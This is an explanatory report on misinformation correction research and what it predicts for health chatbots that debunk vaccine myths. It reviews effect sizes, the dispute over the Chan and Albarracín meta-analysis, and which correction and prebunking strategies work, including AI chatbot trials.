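# What Misinformation Correction Research Predicts for Health Chatbots That Debunk

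## What a correction is and how its effect is measured

Researchers who study misinformation correction measure how much a false belief weakens after someone tells the believer it is false, and whether the person then behaves differently. Psychologists have run experiments on this since the 1980s, at first with short written reports and later with fact-checks and health leaflets. AI chatbots are a newer setting. In June, KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, reported that 29% of adults use AI chatbots at least monthly for health information and advice. Some of these users already hold a false belief when they ask.

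Suppose the mother of a one-year-old tells a chatbot that she is refusing the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine because it causes autism. She adds that a friend's son stopped talking a few weeks after his injection. The chatbot answers that the vaccine does not cause autism, and that researchers who compared large numbers of vaccinated and unvaccinated children found autism no more common among the vaccinated. It adds that the first dose is due at 12 to 15 months, around the age when many parents begin to notice signs of autism, so in some families the signs will appear soon after the vaccine by coincidence. The mother replies that drug companies pay for the studies. The chatbot answers that objection too, and the conversation continues for several rounds.

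Her claim is *misinformation*, meaning a claim that is false by the best available evidence, whatever the intention behind it. She means no harm, and neither did her friend. *Misinformation and Its Correction* (2020), a review chapter, lists other definitions. Some scholars restrict the word to falsehoods that people spread innocently. Others restrict it to claims that people first accept as true and later see retracted, which oddly excludes falsehoods that nobody rebuts. This report leaves intention out of the definition because outsiders can rarely establish it. The speaker's identity does not matter either. CBS News, in *CDC website changes to include false claim about autism and vaccines*, reported that political appointees had altered a page of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The mother could now cite an official page, but her claim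 would still be false.

The chatbot's reply is a *correction*, or debunking. A correction is given after someone has encountered or come to believe a false claim, and it says that the claim is false and usually why. *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a retraction, which simply denies the claim, from a refutation, which explains what is wrong with it. The chatbot's reply is a refutation because it includes the point about the timing of the first dose. If a midwife had warned the mother during pregnancy that she would probably hear this claim, and taught her to recognise its faulty reasoning, that would have been *prebunking*, a warning or lesson given before someone encounters a false claim. Prebunking and debunking are not always easy to separate, since a reader may see a "false" label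 before reading a social media post and an explanatory comment after it.

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI that produces a chatbot's text, wrote the replies to fit what the mother had written. An *AI dialogue* is a conversation of several turns, like this one, in which an LLM responds to a person's own reasons for a belief. A leaflet cannot do this because its writer has to guess at those reasons and would not know that the mother's reason was her friend's son.

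### Three kinds of chatbot

A user might be talking to any of three quite different kinds of chatbot. One is the experimental persuader, an LLM that researchers instruct to argue participants out of a false belief. The researchers ask participants how strongly they hold the belief before and after the conversation. Because the participants have agreed to take part and mostly stay to the end, the experiment measures how much the arguments can change the belief of someone who hears them out.

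Another is the official question-answering service, such as America.gov, which the White House launched on 29 September 2026, promising "simple answers only from official government sources". In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026) asked it 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found both right and wrong answers. Its health answers cite federal health agencies, including the CDC. Restricting a chatbot to official sources therefore protects its users only while those sources are reliable, and the altered CDC page is a reason to check them.

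Most people, though, will be using a general assistant such as ChatGPT, where false claims come up while it is helping with something else. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) describes an informal test at a University of Pennsylvania research centre. ChatGPT answered that the best available evidence shows no causal link between the vaccine and autism. Staff then asked for help in refusing the vaccine. When they asked what to tell a doctor in support of that decision, ChatGPT suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to go through the evidence behind each worry. When they asked for key papers on the vaccine's health risks, it said it would separate real adverse effects from retracted findings, but it listed no papers.

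One centre's trial of one assistant is weak evidence, and chatbots have done worse in other tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a study published in the *Lancet* in January in which even the most reliable general chatbot treated more than 10% of fabricated claims as true, and the worst more than half. Companies have since updated many of those models. People who consult chatbots also differ from the general public. In KFF's poll (2026), adults who often used social media or AI for health information were more likely to endorse vaccine myths. This is a correlation, so chatbots may spread the myths, or people who already doubt vaccines may prefer a chatbot to a doctor.

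### Why a false belief can survive a correction

The *correction effect* is how much a correction lowers belief in a false claim compared with no correction. A correction rarely removes all of the claim's influence, and what remains is called the *continued influence effect*. The classic demonstration uses a story about a warehouse fire. Participants read a series of short messages, including one that attributes the fire to volatile chemicals in a closet and a later one that reports the closet was empty. They then answer questions that require inference, such as what the authorities should do next. Many still reason as if the chemicals had been there, even when they can recall the correction.

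Psychologists explain this partly by memory. After a correction, both the claim and the correction remain in memory. According to the *model-updating account*, people build a mental picture of what caused what. A correction that only denies the claim leaves a gap in this picture, so people keep the false cause because they have no other. According to the *retrieval-failure account*, the problem arises later, when the familiar claim comes to mind automatically but remembering that it is false takes effort.

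Repetition makes a statement seem more true because people find it easier to take in when they have heard it before, and they mistake that ease for a sign of truth. This error is called the illusory truth effect. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, cite earlier experiments that found this effect across age groups, for statements that contradicted what participants already knew, and after delays of up to a month.

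People also defend beliefs that are part of their identity. A mother whose friends all refuse vaccines may take a correction about vaccines as an attack on herself, and respond by discrediting its source or searching for counterarguments. Psychologists call this *motivated reasoning* because she reasons toward the conclusion she wants to reach.

The accounts are compatible. For a long time, evidence for the model-updating account was indirect. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tested it by questioning 435 people about a fictitious news report while they were still reading it. In the report, one source accused a company of dumping toxic chemicals near a waterworks, and another source then withdrew the accusation. Each source was a journalist or a blogger, and readers learned which either just before the source's statement or only after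 it. When readers knew beforehand, they continued to blame the company more if the accuser was credible and less if the retractor was credible. The understanding of events that readers had formed by the end of the retraction accounted for all of the accuser's effect and part of the retractor's. When readers learned only afterwards, credibility made no difference, even though they knew it well before the final questions, which a pure retrieval account has trouble explaining.

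If the model-updating account is right, the most useful sentence in the chatbot's first reply was the one about timing, because it gives the mother another explanation to replace "the vaccine did it". The experiment doesn't test motivated reasoning, however, because people have no personal stake in an invented waterworks. On that question, Ecker and colleagues see growing agreement that even corrections that contradict a person's worldview usually do some good.

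### From belief to vaccination

A health service talking to this mother wants her son to get the vaccine, but most studies don't measure whether that happens. A study can measure *belief*, which is how true she thinks the claim is; *attitude*, which is how favourably she regards vaccines in general; *intention*, which is what she says she will do; or *uptake*, which is what she then does. Belief is best measured as a degree, because a yes-or-no question would miss someone who moves from fairly sure to doubtful. KFF (2026) reported in July that more people were uncertain about common vaccine myths than definitely believed them.

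Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2014), in *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, followed one correction through several of these outcomes. Their 1,759 participants were American parents, surveyed in 2011. Some read CDC text on the lack of evidence that MMR causes autism, while a control group read about bird feeding. The parents then rated three things:

- their agreement that "some vaccines cause autism in healthy children";
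- the likelihood that children would suffer serious side effects from MMR;
- the likelihood that they would give MMR to a future child.

Agreement with the autism claim fell. In the third of parents with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines, the estimated share who strongly agreed fell from 8.9% to 5.1%. Concern about side effects did not change detectably. Intention to vaccinate also fell in that same third. An estimated 45% of those who read the correction were very likely to vaccinate a future child, against 70% in the control group. Nyhan and colleagues suspect that these parents defended their attitude by thinking of other objections. Because belief fell, this result differs from a *backfire effect*, in which a correction leaves belief in the false claim higher than before, or higher than with no correction. The drop in intention comes from a subgroup, and the estimate of how far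 that subgroup differed from the most favourable parents is extremely imprecise.

A much larger experiment found no such harm, and no benefit to intention either. In *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, Porter, Velez and Wood (2023) showed fact-checks to participants from a pool of 10,600 people. The fact-checks made beliefs more accurate by 0.16 points on a four-point scale, but did not detectably change attitudes to vaccines or the intention to get one. The study had a good chance of detecting a shift in attitude as small as 0.055 standard deviations (a unit explained below), so any real shift was probably tiny. For intention, the smallest shift it had a good chance of detecting was 0.27 standard deviations, so it could have missed an effect large enough to matter to a health service.

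A correction can change one outcome without changing the next for ordinary reasons. The mother may have other reasons not to vaccinate besides the autism claim. Many parents already intend to vaccinate, so a correction can't raise their answers much. Parents who intend to vaccinate still need an available appointment, a partner's agreement and a child who is well on the day. Neither team could observe whether parents went on to vaccinate, because both relied on what people told them. Ecker and colleagues do cite experiments in which corrections changed what people intended or did, such as whether they would share a post, and others in which they did not.

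### Reading an effect size

Suppose researchers ask people how confident they are, from 0 to 100, that MMR causes autism. Afterwards the control group averages 60 and the group that read a correction averages 50. The correction effect is 10 points. To compare it with results on other scales, researchers divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. The result is the *effect size d*. With a standard deviation of 25:

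d = (60 − 50) / 25 = 0.4

If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the corrected group is then less convinced than about 66% of the control group. The groups still overlap heavily, and a person picked at random from the corrected group will be less convinced than one picked at random from the control group about 61% of the time. The average also doesn't show how many people changed their minds. An average drop of 10 points could mean that everyone dropped by 10, or that one person in five dropped by 50 and the rest didn't change.

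Many reviews report Hedges' g, which is d with a slight adjustment for small samples. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies and found that repetition increased perceived truth by g = 0.37, or about 9 points on the scale above. Schmid and Bauer (2026), in *Impact of Exposure to Health Misinformation on Belief in Health Misinformation*, pooled 14 studies of how exposure to health misinformation affects belief in it. The average effect was 0.24, about 6 points, with a plausible range of 0.10 to 0.38. The effect was 0.41 for longer texts and 0.06 for short statements, the latter indistinguishable from zero. If these figures are taken at face value, a correction with a d of 0.4 would roughly cancel the effect of one exposure to a long piece of misinformation.

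The 0.16 that Porter and colleagues found on a scale from 1 to 4 is about 5 points out of 100, but its d depends on how much their participants differed from one another. If a study admits only firm believers, their answers vary less, and the standard deviation might be 12.5 points, compared with 25 for the general public. A 10-point fall would then give a d of 0.8 among believers and 0.4 among the public, although the correction moved both groups equally far.

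The measured effect of a correction depends on the comparison group. People often answer the same question differently on two occasions even when nothing has changed, and *test-retest reliability* is how closely their two answers agree. Where it is low, people selected for very high first answers will tend to give lower ones the second time, with or without a correction. If believers' average rating falls by 10 points after they talk to a chatbot, and a control group's falls by 3 after talking about something else, the correction effect is 7 points. A study can instead use an *active comparator*, a group that gets the best existing alternative, such as an official leaflet. If the leaflet readers' average falls by 8 points, the chatbot's advantage is 2 points, which is a d of 0.08 if the standard deviation is 25.

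## How much corrections reduce false beliefs about health and science

Single experiments on corrections disagree widely, so researchers combine them by *meta-analysis*. They convert each result to a common scale such as d and average the results, usually giving more weight to more precise studies. They report the average with a 95% confidence interval, which is its plausible range. Published averages for corrections run from 0.11 to 1.33. Much of that gap comes from differences in what each team included in its average, and the lowest figure comes from a method that made a moderate effect look close to zero.

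### Estimates before 2023

The largest measured reductions in false belief come from laboratory experiments. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) pooled 52 samples with 6,878 participants and found that corrections lowered belief by 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100, that is about 30 points. The false claims had raised belief by 2.41 to 3.08 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations remained after the correction.

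Effects this large are rare in psychology, and the material probably explains much of their size. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Debunking Study Suggests Ways to Counter Misinformation and Correct 'Fake News'* describes samples from 20 experiments in eight research reports. Participants read about a warehouse fire, a traffic accident or a robbery, or about political claims such as the "death panels" in the 2010 US health care law. Someone who first heard of a warehouse ten minutes ago has no other reason to believe there were chemicals in it and loses nothing by giving up that belief. A mother who refuses the MMR vaccine because of what happened to her friend's son has a personal reason for her belief and may find it harder to give up.

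Walter and Murphy's meta-analysis of 2018 gave a lower average. They reported it as a correlation, r = 0.35, which converts to d as follows when the two groups are of equal size:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.70 / 0.94 ≈ 0.75

In 2021 Walter and other colleagues studied corrections of health misinformation on social media, which is closer to what a health chatbot has to correct. They pooled 24 studies from before the COVID-19 pandemic, with 6,086 participants in total, and found an average correction effect of d = 0.40, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.55. That is about 10 points on the same scale. They could not rule out *publication bias*, which occurs when studies with the hoped-for result are published more often than others.

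Their studies also did not all make the same comparison. Most compared people who saw a false claim and its correction with people who saw only the false claim. Three used a control group that saw neither, which tests whether seeing a claim with its correction leaves people better or worse informed than never seeing the claim. A newer health meta-analysis by Schmid and Bauer covers 18,115 people, but it measures the effect of exposure to misinformation, so it cannot replace this estimate.

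Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that a correction does not entirely remove a false claim's effect. The remaining effect was small (r = −0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation) and only just distinguishable from zero. The remaining effect in *Debunking* was seven to ten times as large.

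### How a correction that works can score zero

In June 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín, two of the four researchers behind the 2017 analysis, published *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*. It covered 205 effects from 74 research reports, with 60,861 participants. According to its abstract, "attempts to debunk science-relevant misinformation were, on average, not successful". The average effect was d = 0.19, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.43. Chan and Albarracín later found that they had miscoded some effects. The corrected version has 245 effects from 75 studies and an average of d = 0.11, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.26.

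The 0.11 figure mixes two quantities, though most readers would take it to be the average correction effect. The false claim that eating ants cures COVID, from *Meaningless Means #4* (Simmons, 2025), a post on a research methods blog, can illustrate this. Suppose people rate their belief in the claim at 20 out of 100. Their belief rises to 60 after they read fake evidence, then falls to 40 after they read a correction.

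- The correction effect is what the correction achieved: 60 − 40 = 20.
- The persistence effect is what the correction left undone: 40 − 20 = 20.

Chan and Albarracín measured both how much a correction reduced false belief and how much false belief persisted after it. They gave the persistence effects a negative sign, pooled them with the correction effects, and called the result the *debunking effect*. If fake evidence raises false belief by 40 points and a correction lowers it by 20, the debunking effect is the average of +20 and −20, which is zero, even though the correction removed half of the false belief that the fake evidence had created.

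The table shows the score for other outcomes, always with belief starting at 20 and rising to 60.

| Belief after the correction | Correction effect | Persistence, sign reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +40 | 0 | +20 |
| 40 | +20 | −20 | 0 |
| 50 | +10 | −30 | −10 |
| 60 | 0 | −40 | −20 |

Write B for belief at the start, M for belief after the misinformation and C for belief after the correction. The average is then:

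[(M − C) − (C − B)] / 2 = (B + M) / 2 − C

The term (B + M) / 2 is the halfway point between the starting belief and the belief after misinformation. The score is positive only if the correction brings belief below that point, so a score of zero means the correction undid half of the misinformation's effect. A correction that lowers belief from 60 to 50 scores −10. Chan and Albarracín describe a negative score as backfiring, but the word usually means that a correction raised belief, in this case above 60.

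Unlike in the example, only 28% of the experiments in the real dataset measured both quantities, while 45% measured only the correction effect and 27% only persistence. The pooled average therefore depends partly on how many experiments of each type researchers ran. If more experiments had studied persistence, the average would have been lower, even if the corrections had worked just as well.

### The objections and the reply

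Simmons compares the method to judging a diet by averaging the pounds lost with the pounds not lost. If someone wanted to lose 10 pounds and lost 5, the diet would wrongly appear to have had no effect. Using the corrected data, he calculated the two effects separately and found a correction effect of d = 0.48 and a reversed persistence effect of −0.39, both clearly different from zero. The combined effect was slightly positive mainly because the dataset contains more correction effects than persistence effects.

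In October 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the meta-analysis, printed a similar critique by Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. The team, which included Ullrich Ecker, lead author of the 2022 review on why misinformation resists correction, blamed the null result on "inappropriate pooling of two distinct effect types". They examined 52 papers that cite the meta-analysis and judged that 18 (35%) used it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect on science misinformation.

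In their reply to Simmons, Chan and Albarracín use "correction" to mean lowering a belief and "debunking" to mean eliminating it, so a correction effect can be significant even when the debunking effect is not. On the corrected data, they estimate the correction effect at d = 0.39 (interval 0.28 to 0.50); Simmons's 0.48 comes from a different statistical model. They estimate reversed persistence at −0.34 (interval −0.55 to −0.12). They say their average never meant that corrections have no success, "just that they do not fare well against the misinformation". They also object that they combined the effects with a multivariate method and did not technically average them, but this makes little practical difference because Simmons found that a simple average of all the effects gives the same 0.11.

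Chan and Albarracín (2025) explain why they pooled the results in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. They write that few experiments measured both effects, so pooling let them use many more results. They had also registered in advance a plan to study *moderators*, the features that make corrections work better or worse, and this works better with a larger dataset. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Research Identifies Factors That Make Correcting Misinformation About Science More Successful*, which announced the original paper in 2023, does present it as a study of when corrections work and when they fail. Chan and Albarracín add that combining different measures is standard in meta-analysis, and that correction effects alone would not show how much misinformation survives.

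A health service should want to know how much false belief remains after a correction. Separate averages for correction and persistence show this, but a single score in which they offset each other hides it. Pooling can also hide a moderator. In *Debunking*, more detailed corrections were associated with both larger correction effects and larger persistence effects. Once persistence has a negative sign, those two associations push the pooled score in opposite directions.

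The meta-analysis's vocabulary is harder to defend. Chan and Albarracín rechecked the 52 citing papers and found that only six wrongly treated the meta-analysis as evidence against corrections, compared with the 18 that Butler and colleagues had counted. Much of the difference comes from how they classified papers that said debunking does not work. One of these, by Hornsey and colleagues, calls debunking individual myths "relatively ineffective". Chan and Albarracín do not count it as a misreading, because it refers to the debunking effect. Someone deciding whether to pay for a correction campaign would still conclude from that sentence that corrections fail. The meta-analysis also has "correction effects" in its title. Albarracín co-authored *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), an American Psychological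 Association consensus statement that appeared two weeks after the reply and defines debunking as "the correction of misinformation".

### Publication bias

The strongest part of the reply concerns studies that may never have been published. Researchers look for them with a *funnel plot*, a graph of each study's effect against its precision. Large studies should cluster near the average and small ones should scatter evenly on both sides, forming a funnel. A gap on one side suggests that some small studies are missing.

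Chan and Albarracín found that results were missing from opposite sides of the funnel plot for the two effects. The correction effects lacked results in which corrections did little or nothing, and the persistence effects lacked results in which little misinformation survived. Chan and Albarracín suggest that people who study corrections avoid publishing failures, while those who study persistence avoid publishing cases in which the misinformation went away. Pooling the two sets made the funnel plot more symmetrical, which they regard as a reason to trust the pooled figure more.

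However, combining two lopsided sets of results can produce a symmetrical graph even when studies are still missing, and the two biases cancel only if they are equally strong. A funnel plot can also be lopsided for reasons other than missing studies, for instance if small studies use simpler claims that are easier to correct. Still, the gap is a reason to suspect that 0.39 is too high. The 2017 figures may be too high as well, since the team had already noticed these biases then and could not fully resolve them.

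It is uncertain how serious the publication bias is. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reran the analysis from the original data and code. They reproduced the main result but found less evidence of publication bias than the original paper did, and none in one test. When they used other standard methods of meta-analysis, the debunking effect became statistically significant. Because its significance depends on the method, the result is a poor basis for a firm conclusion about whether debunking works.

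### What both sides accept

Butler and colleagues wrote that corrections often reduce the effects of misinformation meaningfully but rarely eliminate them, and Chan and Albarracín quote that sentence with approval. Nobody in this dispute now claims that corrections do nothing or that they completely eliminate a false belief. The remaining disagreement is about emphasis, with Chan and Albarracín pointing out that a minor reduction in a false belief may be too small to change attitudes or behaviour.

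The most useful estimates are the correction effect of 0.39 for science misinformation and Walter and colleagues' 0.40 for health misinformation on social media, both small to moderate by the usual conventions. They agree closely, although the two reviews may share some studies, since vaccines count as both science and health. This agreement weakens the 2023 paper's claim that corrections work less well for science than in every other area, including health. That claim rested on comparing the pooled score with other researchers' correction effects, instead of comparing correction effects with each other. The science and health effects are both well below Walter and Murphy's 0.75 and the laboratory results in *Debunking*.

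The separate estimates also give a rough idea of how much of the damage a correction repairs. Corrections removed 0.39 standard deviations of false belief and left 0.34, so they undid a little over half:

0.39 / (0.39 + 0.34) ≈ 53%

This is only an approximation, because most of the experiments provided only one of the two numbers. It also applies best to claims that participants first encountered in the laboratory. No one recorded the mother's belief before she encountered the misinformation, so a chatbot trial with people like her can measure how far belief falls but not what share of the misinformation's influence is gone.

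Corrections seem to reduce conspiracy beliefs, which overlap with beliefs about vaccines, by a roughly similar amount. *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work best* (Dolan, 2026) describes a meta-analysis in which direct fact-checking and alternative explanations modestly reduced conspiracy beliefs.

### Why an average is a poor forecast for one chatbot

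The interval from 0.28 to 0.50 describes the average effect across many studies, so a new chatbot's effect could fall outside it. The interval narrows as researchers add studies, even if the studies differ as much as ever.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much they do differ. An interval of that width implies a standard error of about 0.056 for the average. About 55 of the 75 studies measured a correction effect. If they all counted equally, the standard deviation of their individual results would be:

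0.056 × √55 ≈ 0.42

Roughly 95% of the studies would fall within two standard deviations of the average, between about −0.4 and 1.2. Part of that spread comes from chance variation in small samples, so the true effects must lie closer together. The full range is still several times wider than the confidence interval. A few results in the combined dataset were more than 3 standard deviations from the average.

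Simmons goes further and tells readers not to cite any of these averages, including his own 0.48. He argues that meta-analyses mix sound studies with badly designed ones, and also mix studies that ask different questions. He had earlier given the example of a review of "nudges" that combined an experiment on whether people eat more when they get bigger portions with one on whether bedtime reminders make them sleep longer, though no real intervention has the average of those two effects. He recommends reading the individual studies carefully and drawing conclusions from them.

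This is sound advice about interpreting an average, but it is too strict for someone deciding how many people to recruit for a trial. That person needs a starting figure, and 0.4 is more defensible than 1.2 or zero. Large single studies can still find much smaller effects. Porter, Velez and Wood tested fact-checks in ten countries and found that they moved belief by the equivalent of 5 points out of 100, about half the 10 points that an effect of 0.4 would mean if the standard deviation were 25.

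A chatbot could be more or less effective than the corrections in the pooled studies. Those corrections were typically fixed texts, so a chatbot that answers each person's own objections might work better. But many participants had only just heard the false claim, while a parent who has turned down a vaccine may have believed one for years. Researchers also often measure belief within minutes of the correction, whereas a health service needs the change to last until the appointment.

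The comparison group matters at least as much. We can't use an average correction effect of 0.4 to predict how much better a chatbot would do than an official leaflet, because the leaflet is also a correction.

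## Which correction strategies work

The average correction effect of 0.39 covers everything from a one-word label to a page of argument. Researchers can test which kind works better by randomly assigning people to different versions of a correction, so that any reliable difference in belief comes from the wording. They can also use meta-analysis to check whether studies that used a certain kind of correction found larger effects. A meta-analysis covers far more people, but its studies also differ in topic, participants and questionnaire, any of which could produce the larger effects.

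### What the correction contains

The simplest strategy is to label a claim "false" without explanation. In theory, the person later recalls the label along with the claim. Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing Matters When Correcting Fake News*, labelled news headlines "true" or "false" just before, during or just after people read them. A week later, labels shown after the headline had reduced misjudgements by 25.3% compared with no labels, labels shown during reading by 8.6%, and labels shown beforehand by 5.7%. A bare label can work, at least for headlines in which readers have little at stake, but it doesn't address the mother's story about her friend's son.

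An explanation with a factual alternative is meant to fill the gap that a denial leaves in someone's understanding of events. Johnson and Seifert (1994) tested this with the warehouse fire in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*. Participants relied less on the absent chemicals when they also learned of another possible cause, arson, than when they learned only that the closet had been empty. In Walter and Murphy's 2018 meta-analysis, corrections that restored a coherent story had a larger effect (r = 0.55, d ≈ 1.3) than fact-checks (r = 0.25, d ≈ 0.5). Some of that advantage may again come from using invented stories.

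The broadest evidence on beliefs that people already hold comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, Stasielowicz pooled 273 effects from 56 samples with 27,996 participants. The average effect was g = 0.16 (interval 0.12 to 0.20), less than half the figure for science corrections. According to Dolan, interventions did better when they offered an alternative explanation or checked the dates, timelines and numbers in a specific claim, and worse when they used ridicule or general lessons in scepticism.

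Stasielowicz estimates that interventions that follow several of the recommendations could have effects above 0.3. One recommendation is to measure belief with more than one question, which makes a change easier to detect but doesn't make the correction more persuasive. He also rated 82% of the studies at high risk of bias, largely because participants can guess what the researchers hope to find.

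A detailed rebuttal gives people more reasons to drop the claim and more information to replace it with. Detailed corrections do better in the meta-analyses, but direct comparisons are less clear. The supplement to Chan and Albarracín's *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (2023) lists results study by study. In Ferrero and colleagues' first experiment on misconceptions about education, corrections with a refutation text had an effect of about 1.4, compared with 0.45 without one. In their second experiment, the text made no clear difference, with all effects between 0.41 and 0.56. In a health experiment by Andrews, a simple correction had an effect of 0.56, and one that explained causes had an effect of only 0.13. Each of those comparisons involved about 115 people, so chance could account for part of the gap.

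The supplement needs to be used carefully because one of its rows gives an effect size of 10.07. This is almost certainly an error, since it would put the two groups' averages ten standard deviations apart.

Many health leaflets print each myth beside the matching fact, so that readers notice the conflict and update their memory. Others use what some call a "truth sandwich", with the fact first and last and the myth in between. Both formats repeat the myth, and the next section covers whether that backfires. *Correction Format Has a Limited Role When Debunking Misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) compared corrections that opened with the myth and corrections that opened with the fact. The order made little difference as long as the corrections contained the same elements.

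Corrections can also expose the misleading technique behind a claim, such as treating one event as the cause of another because it came first. People may then recognise the technique in other claims. *Effective Strategies for Rebutting Science Denialism in Public Discussions* (Schmid and Betsch, 2019) reports six experiments in which participants followed a discussion with someone who denied the science, usually on vaccination. Answering with facts and exposing the technique each reduced the damage to attitudes and intentions, but doing both brought no clear extra benefit. The 2023 supplement lists a similar result from Vraga and colleagues, with an effect of 1.35 for corrections based on logic and 1.10 for those based on facts.

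### Fear, self-affirmation and empathy

Fear appeals are meant to make the disease more frightening than the vaccine. Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues tested two in 2014, in the same experiment as the CDC's correction of the autism claim. Some parents saw photographs of children with measles, mumps or rubella, and others read a mother's account of her baby's dangerous illness. The photographs increased belief that vaccines cause autism, the mother's account increased belief in serious side effects from vaccines, and neither made parents more willing to vaccinate.

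Similar material had more success in *Countering Antivaccination Attitudes* (Horne, Powell and colleagues, 2015). People who learned about the risks of the diseases became more favourable to vaccines, while a correction of the autism claim did no better than an unrelated text. The two teams measured different outcomes, and a fear appeal could improve someone's general attitude to vaccines without weakening a specific false belief about them. There is little reason for a chatbot to begin a correction of the autism claim with material about sick children.

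Self-affirmation exercises ask people to write about a value that matters to them before they read a correction. In theory, people who feel secure have less need to defend a belief. In *The Roles of Information Deficits and Identity Threat in the Prevalence of Misperceptions*, Nyhan and Reifler (2019) found that showing people the facts in a chart reduced misperceptions more consistently than self-affirmation did.

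Empathetic replies, which acknowledge a person's worry before correcting the claim, also aim to reduce this defensiveness. *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation* (Szabó, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which empathetic chatbots raised people's intention to get vaccinated. It also cites work by Fasce and colleagues with vaccine-hesitant patients in Romania. Their attitudes and willingness to get vaccinated improved after either motivational interviewing, which draws out a person's own reasons for change, or empathetic refutational interviewing, which adds a rebuttal to empathy. Because the second method combines the two, its success doesn't show what the empathy contributed.

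### Which moderators held

Chan and Albarracín's 2023 analysis found that corrections worked better when they were detailed, when people were probably already familiar with both sides of the issue, and when the issue was not politically polarised. They worked less well on health than on other topics. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's announcement, Chan advises correctors to give detail, familiarise the audience with the topic and keep politics out of it. If the topic is already polarised, she advises writing the correction to fit the recipient's politics.

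These findings describe the pooled score (0.11 in the corrected data), which includes more than the correction effect. A feature that happened to be common in studies of persistence would lower that score even if it did no harm, so the moderator findings are less certain than the separate correction effect of 0.39.

Detail has the most support of the three, because the correction effects in *Debunking* agree with Stasielowicz's result on checking specific dates and numbers. Polarisation has some independent support, since Walter and Murphy found smaller effects for political misinformation (r = 0.15) than for health misinformation (r = 0.27). The evidence on familiarity is weaker because the analysis recorded only whether participants were *likely* to know the topic. The MMR claim has become political in the United States, so it will probably be harder for a chatbot to correct there than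 the health average suggests.

### Debunking compared with prebunking

Prebunking is modeled on vaccination. People see a weakened form of a false argument together with its refutation, which is supposed to prepare them for the full-strength version. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) cites evidence that prebunking can also help people who have already seen the claim.

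Debunking has usually done better than prebunking in studies that compared them, including Brashier and colleagues' experiment with headlines. Walter and Murphy's meta-analysis found an effect of r = 0.38 (d ≈ 0.8) for rebuttals and 0.16 (d ≈ 0.3) for warnings in advance. One review of conspiracy beliefs points the other way. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies with 7,179 participants and found most interventions ineffective. Those that taught critical thinking did best. In Scimex's *How can you counteract a conspiracy theorist's beliefs?*, the team adds that counterarguments worked best before people encountered the misinformation. Stasielowicz's later analysis, which has almost four times as many participants, favours specific fact-checks over general scepticism.

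Researchers also disagree about whether prebunking helps people tell true from false or only makes them more suspicious of everything. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* (Meyer, Enders and colleagues, 2024) cites a reanalysis in which prebunking games did not improve people's ability to separate true news from fake. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) cites a newer meta-analysis in which prebunking did improve it.

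Linegar and colleagues tested prebunking by AI on 5,432 US voters. Participants read an article or talked to a chatbot about false election rumours, or received material on a neutral topic. They then read real articles that made the false claims. Prebunking lowered belief in the rumours by 0.32 points on an 11-point scale, and by 0.20 points in a follow-up after the election. The article and the chatbot worked about equally well, but the trial assigned only 624 people to articles, so it could have missed a small difference. Average belief was 4.7 out of 10 at the start, and about 7 among Republicans, so for many participants the intervention was partly debunking.

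Szabó and colleagues built Forty, a chatbot based on GPT-4o that applies prebunking to health. Participants start with a true belief, for example about brushing their teeth, binge drinking or the benefits of exercise for mental health. Forty poses as a doubter and gets them to refute common misconceptions. Participants then read a persuasive essay that argues against the true belief and misuses citations.

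The team recruited 65 people and analysed data from 61. Each completed four lessons: one with Forty, one reading a supportive essay, one writing their own refutations, and one with no preparation. They rated their certainty on a 15-point scale before and after the hostile essay.

| Preparation | Average fall in certainty |
|---|---|
| Forty | 0.50 |
| Writing | 1.62 |
| Reading | 1.80 |
| None | 2.18 |

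Forty beat no preparation in a direct comparison (p = 0.001, where p is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two were equally good). It did not reliably beat reading (p = 0.07) or writing (p = 0.08), and a test across all four conditions was not significant either. In a model that allowed for differences between people and topics, Forty's advantage over no preparation shrank to 0.32 points, with a standard error of 0.38.

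The University of Oulu's *AI chatbot shows promise in combating health misinformation* nevertheless announced that Forty had outperformed reading and writing. This rests on a further analysis, in which the team compared each person's result under each method with the same person's result without preparation. But when the same people try every method, that adjustment cancels out:

(none − Forty) − (none − reading) = reading − Forty

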